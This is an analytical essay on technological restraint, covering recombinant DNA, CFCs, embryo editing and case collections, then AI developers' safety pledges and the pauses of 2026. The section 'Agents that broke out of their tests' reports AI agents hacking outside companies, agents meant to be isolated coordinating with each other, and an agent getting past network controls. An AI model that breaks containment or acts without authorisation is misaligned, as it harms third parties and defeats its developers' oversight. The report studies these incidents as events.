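Berg, Baltimore and colleagues took the decisive step in July 1974, when they asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment in their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer also signed the letter, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*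 notes, although it restricted their own line of research.

The National Library of Medicine reports that scientists universally observed this moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. It had a partial precedent in 1939, when, according to Time's *Doomsday*, a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. The attempt failed at first because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

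In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their decision that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The precautions had four levels, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to passing through airlocks and showering on leaving. Scientists were still to defer experiments with DNA from very dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of any culture that might make something harmful.

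Agreement became easier when biologists realised they could breed weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside a laboratory. They expected this to make the experiments many orders of magnitude safer, so they could reduce the risk without giving up the research.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research. For some experiments, the guidelines required bacteria so weak that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

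The rules soon loosened as scientists gained experience and found little danger. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization worked together to relax them. The revised guidelines of December 1978 suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas in 1974 the burden had been on the scientists who wanted to do the experiments.

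Some critics objected that scientists had kept control of the matter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the discussion began in a small circle, and the scientists at the 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, although the press was already discussing the latter widely. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A panel of citizens studied the question for several months, then allowed the experiments with extra safeguards.

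This criticism points to a form of path dependence. Berg's committee had treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety, so its letter led to a committee of experts in that field, and people with other concerns had to fight to be heard.

Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists will give up something valuable, because most of the paused work resumed after seven months. Everyone stopped together, nobody yet had a product to sell, and one agency paid for most of the research. These conditions were already changing in 1976, when Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated and which took effect a month later. Unlike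 those states, the biologists did not have to reassure a rival government.

We also do not know whether Pollack's objection or Berg's letter changed what happened. Several people had raised the same concern by 1973, so somebody else might have called for a pause.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed further limits. Around 1981 it largely stopped looking for substitutes because it expected them to cost more and saw no sign of a law that would make customers buy them.

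About twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. They promised to do research and share information but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The convention had already committed governments to further talks, where they could discuss the finding.

DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit. Its scientists had become worried about growing emissions, and an environmental group's lawsuit had made American regulation likely. An international rule would at least apply to DuPont's foreign competitors too, and it would create a market for substitutes in which a company with a large research budget could do well. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasised these commercial motives in *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

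In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

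The protocol punished countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made a country's best choice depend on how many others had joined. When few countries belong, an outsider loses little because it can still trade with all the other outsiders. Once most belong, it loses most of its suppliers and customers, so joining becomes the better choice. As in a stag hunt, the result then depends on whether enough countries expect the others to join.

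The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country now belongs. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was again releasing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after China cracked down on producers. Air sampling can detect this kind of cheating without factory inspections.

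Substitutes explain part of the success, though in 1987 nobody had a finished replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. The limit gave companies a reason to develop one. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them, sometimes at a lower cost than before. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gave much of the credit to expert panels in which engineers from different companies compared solutions. The panels persuaded governments that deeper cuts were practical. In 1990 governments agreed to end most CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Restraint was self-reinforcing in this case because each limit made the next one easier.

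The United States also had unusually good reasons to act. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, so on those figures it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. The protocol shows that well-designed rules can bring in reluctant countries when the leading power already wants a limit. A government that expects an AI race to decide who dominates the world may not want one.

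DuPont could sell its old customers a different refrigerant, but an AI developer that gives up a more capable model may have no comparable substitute to sell.

### Edited embryos

A heritable edit changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR–Cas9, which biologists adapted in 2012 to cut chosen stretches of DNA, made such edits much easier. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists then followed much the same steps as in the 1970s: informal discussions, a published call to hold back, and a larger conference. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both organised Asilomar, helped write a March 2015 article that strongly discouraged attempts to edit embryos for pregnancy.

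That December, an international summit that Baltimore chaired in Washington stated that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. The statement, which nobody had the power to enforce, allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene *CCR5*. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had a reliable way to stop him from passing it to them. He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the American national academies, which had said clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to dissuade him, but none made the plans public.

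More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, and a court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019. China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in 2021. Berg and 17 others called for a global moratorium in 2019. Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it. The breach strengthened the norm, at least in the first few years. This is one of the two results Schelling thought a breach of the nuclear taboo could have.

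People have probably lost little so far from the restraint on embryo editing, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing can also damage other parts of the DNA or change only some of an embryo's cells, so a cautious company would have had a reason to wait even without the norm against it.

Investors have since become interested. In 2025 Cathy Tie launched Manhattan Genomics to develop embryo editing for preventing disease, and another American start-up, Bootstrap Bio, said it wanted to offer edits to parents. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that a third company, Preventive, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and had considered working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law might allow it. Preventive said it would first study whether editing could be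 safe. Three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025. None of the companies had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. It is still unclear whether the norm would survive a safe and profitable technique.

### How the collections find their cases

The longest collection comes from Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed or abandoned promising technologies surprisingly often, including some that their contemporaries thought inevitable. His examples of delay include the flying shuttle, which weavers could have used for thousands of years before its introduction in 1733, and mechanical sawmills in England, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The abandoned projects include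 nuclear-powered aircraft, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and a Soviet plan for a national computer network.

In comments on other people's posts, Maas said that his list contained about 160 candidate cases and that many needed much further investigation. He had rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to advanced AI, but he called these ratings subjective. The list therefore does not establish that there were 160 cases of restraint.

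AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work. They then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the decision-maker gave up and why.

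AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists 11 plausible cases that the project had not investigated, including CFCs, airships and human genetic engineering.

Recombinant DNA does not fit this definition well, because Berg was partly worried about his own staff. DuPont does not fit well either, because it gave up CFCs when it expected regulation and had substitutes to sell. Embryo editing fits better, since scientists worried about children who could not consent, but few people could have made much money from it in 2018.

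### The causes that recur

Maas found that projects ended for many reasons. Officials thought some were unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Infighting or political instability ended others. In a few cases, the people in charge seem to have worried sincerely about risks, treaties or their country's reputation. Maas infers that governments and campaigners have more ways to influence a technology than they would if only its feasibility mattered.

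Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three AI Impacts studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He stressed social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics could lose its reputation as well as its licence. Regulators are also cautious because the public will blame them for approving something dangerous but will rarely thank them for approving something useful. Opponents cite memorable disasters such as Fukushima for decades, though Korzekwa was not sure how much of the opposition those disasters caused.

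His account of nuclear power describes a self-reinforcing process. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a kilowatt by a constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants because of opposition and stricter rules. They learned less and plants stayed expensive, which gave buyers another reason to choose other sources of power.

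Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) found something similar in geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet for $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent damage worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006 a taboo kept scientific papers on the subject to one or two a year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, published an essay that took the idea seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Campaigners helped stop both outdoor experiments that scientists had attempted since 2010, and governments cite the lack of such research as a reason not to proceed.

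One respected scientist weakened this taboo with a single essay, so it was not very firmly locked in. It has weakened further since Heninger wrote. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company that wants to sell the technology, raised $60 million.

Korzekwa's main doubt about the AI Impacts cases is that the people who held back could not have captured most of the value. Faster covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer would not have received the full benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, a small fraction of the worldwide benefit. AI companies can charge customers directly, so they probably face a stronger temptation.

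Both researchers are cautious about applying their findings to AI. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop and earn nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. Korzekwa adds that two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. Norms against nuclear plants can therefore succeed by stopping most of them, but stopping most dangerous AI systems might not be enough.

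### Why the cases shrink under scrutiny

Some well-known examples have a simpler explanation than the one that put them on a list:

| Case | Reason given for the delay or restraint | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, early 1900s | Buyers thought petrol cars more masculine | Petrol cars could travel further and became much cheaper |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | The shoguns restricted them | The country was at peace, so armies needed fewer |
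| Copper needles in orbit, 1960s | The United States abandoned the project | It worked in 1963, but communications satellites were better |
| Covid trials that infect volunteers | Ethics committees opposed them | Ordinary trials were fast because infection was so common |

The Japanese case, which Dafoe also uses, has a further problem. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell showed that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. The shoguns limited guns as weapons of war, but the country did not give them up.

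Maas did this kind of checking on a related question in *Technically Lost*, where he reviewed dozens of technologies that people supposedly knew how to make and then forgot. Many turned out to be myths, to survive somewhere in limited use, or to have been rediscovered, which left what he called a surprisingly short list. If the list of 160 shrinks in the same way, the remaining cases will be more valuable than the original total.

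Inventors propose many more machines than anyone builds, and most fail because they do not work or nobody wants them. It would be a mistake to count these failures as restraint. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, in which historians assume that an abandoned technology must have been useless and overlook the people who rejected it for other reasons. To avoid both mistakes, a researcher has to find out what the decision-makers believed at the time. If they thought the machine would fail, their choice to abandon it tells us little about how today's decision-makers would treat AI, which they expect to succeed.

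### Rates, delays and near misses

A collection that includes only restraint cannot show how common restraint is. 160 cases of restraint would be 32 per cent of the total if people had faced 500 comparably tempting technologies, but 0.3 per cent if they had faced 50,000. Maas argues that there are more cases than he lists because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. That may be so, but the collection also doesn't count the technologies people pursued despite the danger.

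Those other cases matter because someone who knew only about recombinant DNA might conclude that a voluntary pause leads to sensible rules. After several workers died making the additive for leaded petrol, its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1925 while a government committee investigated. This pause lasted about as long as the one before Asilomar, but the committee found no reason for a ban. Sales resumed the next year, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021.

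The length of a delay also matters. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody breaks a norm against a technology. The norm has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty. A list of cases could count either period as successful restraint. A few years might be long enough for AI developers to solve a particular safety problem, so a case of short delay can be useful evidence for a short pause, but it is much weaker evidence for a permanent ban.

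A historian who claims that an early choice changed the outcome needs evidence that a different choice was nearly made. That evidence is unusually clear for Austria, which had finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf by 1978. On 5 November that year, voters rejected opening it by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had suggested that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. Parliament banned nuclear power stations in December, and Austria has never operated one.

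Austria's nuclear station could have opened if the campaign had gone slightly differently, so the usual objection that the result was inevitable is weak here. But we don't know how long the station would have run. Italy shut its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and Austria might have done the same.

### A better test

A better study would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright judged in 2002 that fewer than half of these forecasts had been good and timely. Researchers could sort the rest into innovations that were impossible, unprofitable or deliberately held back. They could do the same with old military budget requests or patent applications. Each source would leave out some technologies, but nobody would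 have chosen its entries for having ended in restraint.

Two people should then classify each case separately, using documents from the time and without knowing the study's hypothesis. On a standard form, they would record whether experts thought the technology would work, who stood to profit, what reasons the decision-makers gave in private, how long the delay lasted and whether a rival went ahead. If the two often disagreed, readers would know the categories were unreliable. AI Impacts' questions about value and causes would be a good basis for the form.

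To test path dependence, researchers need places that started in similar conditions but made different early choices. Close votes are useful because towns that narrowly approved a technology should otherwise be much like towns that narrowly rejected it. A researcher could compare the two groups and see whether they still differed after the costs and the evidence had changed. *Are technologies inevitable* argues that such small-scale replays of technological history show noticeable path dependence, but also suggests that inventors can reach many of the most useful discoveries by different routes.

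Even this study would mostly cover decisions by one government, company or town at a time. An AI race involves rivals who respond to each other, so the most relevant cases would be those in which a competitor could have gone ahead and gained a large advantage. There may be too few of these for statistical analysis, in which case researchers would have to study each one closely.

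## What AI developers have done

AI developers have competitors that could go ahead and gain a large advantage. Since 2018, developers have published promises about how they would behave in a race, and they have revised several. Comparing these promises with what the companies later did gives some idea of which early norms last under competition.

### Two early promises

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published a charter in which it worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could become a race without time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to succeeding first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

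If every developer had made this promise and believed the others, those behind would have had no reason to race in the final stage. But no other leading developer adopted the clause, and OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to meet its condition. OpenAI has not announced that any rival has met it.

OpenAI next tried restraint with GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest because people might use it to mass-produce spam or false news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the risks, but OpenAI could not have kept the capability to itself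 for much longer.

In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights. Most leading American developers later did the same, while Meta and several Chinese companies published their models' weights. Developers therefore kept withholding weights mainly where doing so also protected their revenue.

OpenAI's views had also changed. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in 2025, linked its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that general intelligence would arrive in one sudden jump. The company now expected gradual progress and thought it would learn more about safety by releasing each system and watching how people used it. A norm can therefore weaken because its supporters change their minds about the technology, even without pressure from rivals.

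### Safety frameworks spread

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Days later, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds it had set. By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

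The idea spread from one company to 16 in eight months, which looks like the cascade in Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms. Anthropic's example was only one of the causes. METR's staff had been promoting such policies, the British government had asked six leading companies to publish their safety practices before its November 2023 summit, and governments organised the Seoul commitments.

The frameworks were also easy to adopt. Few models were near the dangerous levels at the time, so a company could promise to stop at a threshold without giving up a product. That promise would be harder to keep when a threshold was close and a rival was about to cross it.

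### Exceptions spread too

In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception to its policy, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge how high that risk was and urge the US government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

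Conditional rules can help maintain standards, because the threat to respond in kind sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the threat works only if players can recognise a defection. As with the whaling permits, each AI company judges this for itself, with incomplete information and a commercial interest in the answer. One careless release, or one wrongly believed to be careless, could lower standards at several companies.

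Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which restraint is easier for a state with a clear lead. The condition also limits how long a pause can last, because the company has to resume once its rivals catch up. Neither an incident nor a new law required the change, so competition is the most likely explanation.

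### Agents that broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

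Other developers soon disclosed similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs found that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta reported an intrusion in August. In September Google said that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal inquired. OpenAI's admission may have encouraged Anthropic's, which came nine days later. Google's conduct suggests that some companies needed outside pressure to disclose such failures.

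In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until the 28th. On 20 September an agent in training got past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had found that the model sometimes acted without authorisation, KTVU reported. In early December *AI #197*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, called its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model.

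Incidents explain these pauses better than imitation does. OpenAI was responding to specific failures of its own systems, and it had ordinary reasons to stop, including the risk of further damage to other companies. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop work while its rivals continue, but not whether it would have done so before anything went wrong.

### From a letter to an accord

More than 1,100 AI workers, including prominent scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help slow AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief. A developer that depends on a few skilled researchers has reason to listen to them, but the endorsement did not oblige either company to slow down.

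The two companies had taken different positions in June. Anthropic called for a joint slowdown or pause and offered to help build the systems needed for it. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

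On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. It also put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals. OpenAI was asking for common rules while working on the technology that could most quickly make them inadequate.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to Amodei, it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. Two months later, Altman cited it in a post as a commitment to set common safety standards (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

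The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, which is very fast for a norm to form. His proposal may have served as a focal point, but the incidents had already embarrassed most of the signatories, who might have accepted something similar anyway. Nvidia had little to give up, since it mainly sells chips.

There has been some follow-through. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Amodei's public commitment. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's own use of AI probably caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. However, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI later announced what Mowshowitz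 described as "at least some form" of embedded evaluation.

### Anthropic's delay and its speed limit

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment, so that the model would more reliably act as its developers intended. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

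Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

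Another measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei described the delay as an experiment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the period.

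A simple example shows why the wait could matter. Suppose a developer takes eight months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Without a wait, the sixth new model arrives after about 16 months, and the gaps between models shrink towards zero. If work stops for 14 days after each model, the sixth arrives after about 18 months. If it stops for 90 days, the sixth arrives after about 31 months, and no later gap can be shorter than the wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay would be smaller.

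The waiting period was one of five principles Amodei proposed for a federal law. The others were risk assessments before training, internal use and release; mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders; embedded evaluators; and a power to block models that reach dangerous thresholds without better safeguards. He argued that voluntary measures were not enough, because only a law could ensure that every developer complied.

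### OpenAI's shared limits

Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and the two men thought every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

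In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders had already suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, and the company's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. The 2026 proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Like the 2018 charter, it makes a promise about a future danger but does not name anyone to decide when that danger has arrived.

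OpenAI did propose a measure of progress, log-perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested on 22 November. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A lower number means better predictions.

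OpenAI published its models' loss on company code that they had not seen in training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expected further important capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50 per cent.

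Companies cannot compare these numbers directly, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models process the same passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens averages 1.00 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 averages 0.77, which looks much better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Averaging over characters would solve this problem, but the measure would still miss most of what models gain from training after the first stage.

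Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is the company's private code. OpenAI still gave up a real advantage by publishing them, since competitors learned how far it had got. By late November no other developer had released comparable figures.

### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for its training run or would see the delayed run begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

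Anthropic told investors in October, before selling shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. The delay was probably real, because a company risks legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, but the disclosure does not show how much the delay slowed Anthropic.

The 14-day wait is harder to check because the same experiment may improve both safety and capability. Embedded evaluators could examine the computer logs to see which projects had used a new model, and judge the doubtful cases. Anthropic has not said that anyone will publish such logs. This is a serious gap if Anthropic hopes rivals will follow, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace only if each can detect a breach quickly.

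The companies also kept releasing products. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous and hostile account. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. The essay and the accord evidently did not stop new releases. But these releases came before the announcement of 30 November, so they are not evidence of how rivals will respond to it. Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

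### Does restraint attract followers?

Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" is that one company's restraint can spread to others. When researchers join Anthropic partly because of a responsible practice, the company encourages them to say so to the employers they turned down. Amodei says that once a few recruits have done this, those employers have "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. In his account, customers and the press can have a similar effect.

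The mechanism requires Anthropic to compete at the frontier, because companies take less notice of a weak rival's practices. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Anthropic's argument that it could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models. Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

The record gives the theory some support, but only for certain practices:

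| Change | Did other developers follow? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Some withheld their models | Reputation at first, then revenue |
| Safety frameworks, 2023–24 | Yes, within eight months | Reputation and requests from governments |
| Exceptions for reckless rivals, 2024–25 | OpenAI added one six months after Anthropic | Competition |
| End of Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Unclear | Competition |
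| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Unclear | Incidents |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | OpenAI did | Incidents and reputation |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | Not by early December | Unclear, though Amodei denies that an incident caused it |

Rivals more readily copied measures that required documents or access than measures that slowed them down. The promise to pause did spread through the Seoul commitments, but Anthropic later removed its own version. It would have had less reason to do so if recruits and customers had rewarded the promise strongly enough. But Anthropic removed its promise in February and held back a training run in November, so weaker promises do not always lead to less careful conduct.

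Law became more important in 2026, but it is not the main explanation for any change in the table. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which made part of the voluntary norm a legal duty. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for a few weeks. Companies that expect the government to intervene may volunteer for rules in the hope of influencing them.

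Amodei's account of recruits is also hard to test, since he gives no figures and describes only his own company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that applicants might praise Anthropic's practices to get hired, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much AI researchers care about them. To test the account, researchers could ask people why they turned down job offers, then check whether the companies they rejected changed their policies soon afterwards. If a practice spread just as fast to companies that had lost no recruits, that would count against his account.

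Mowshowitz's more important objection is that Anthropic encourages two races, one to be responsible and one to build superintelligence. If the best current practice is still far from safe, a small improvement in every developer's safety practices may not compensate for reaching dangerous capabilities sooner. That depends on how much Anthropic has accelerated other developers, which nobody has measured.

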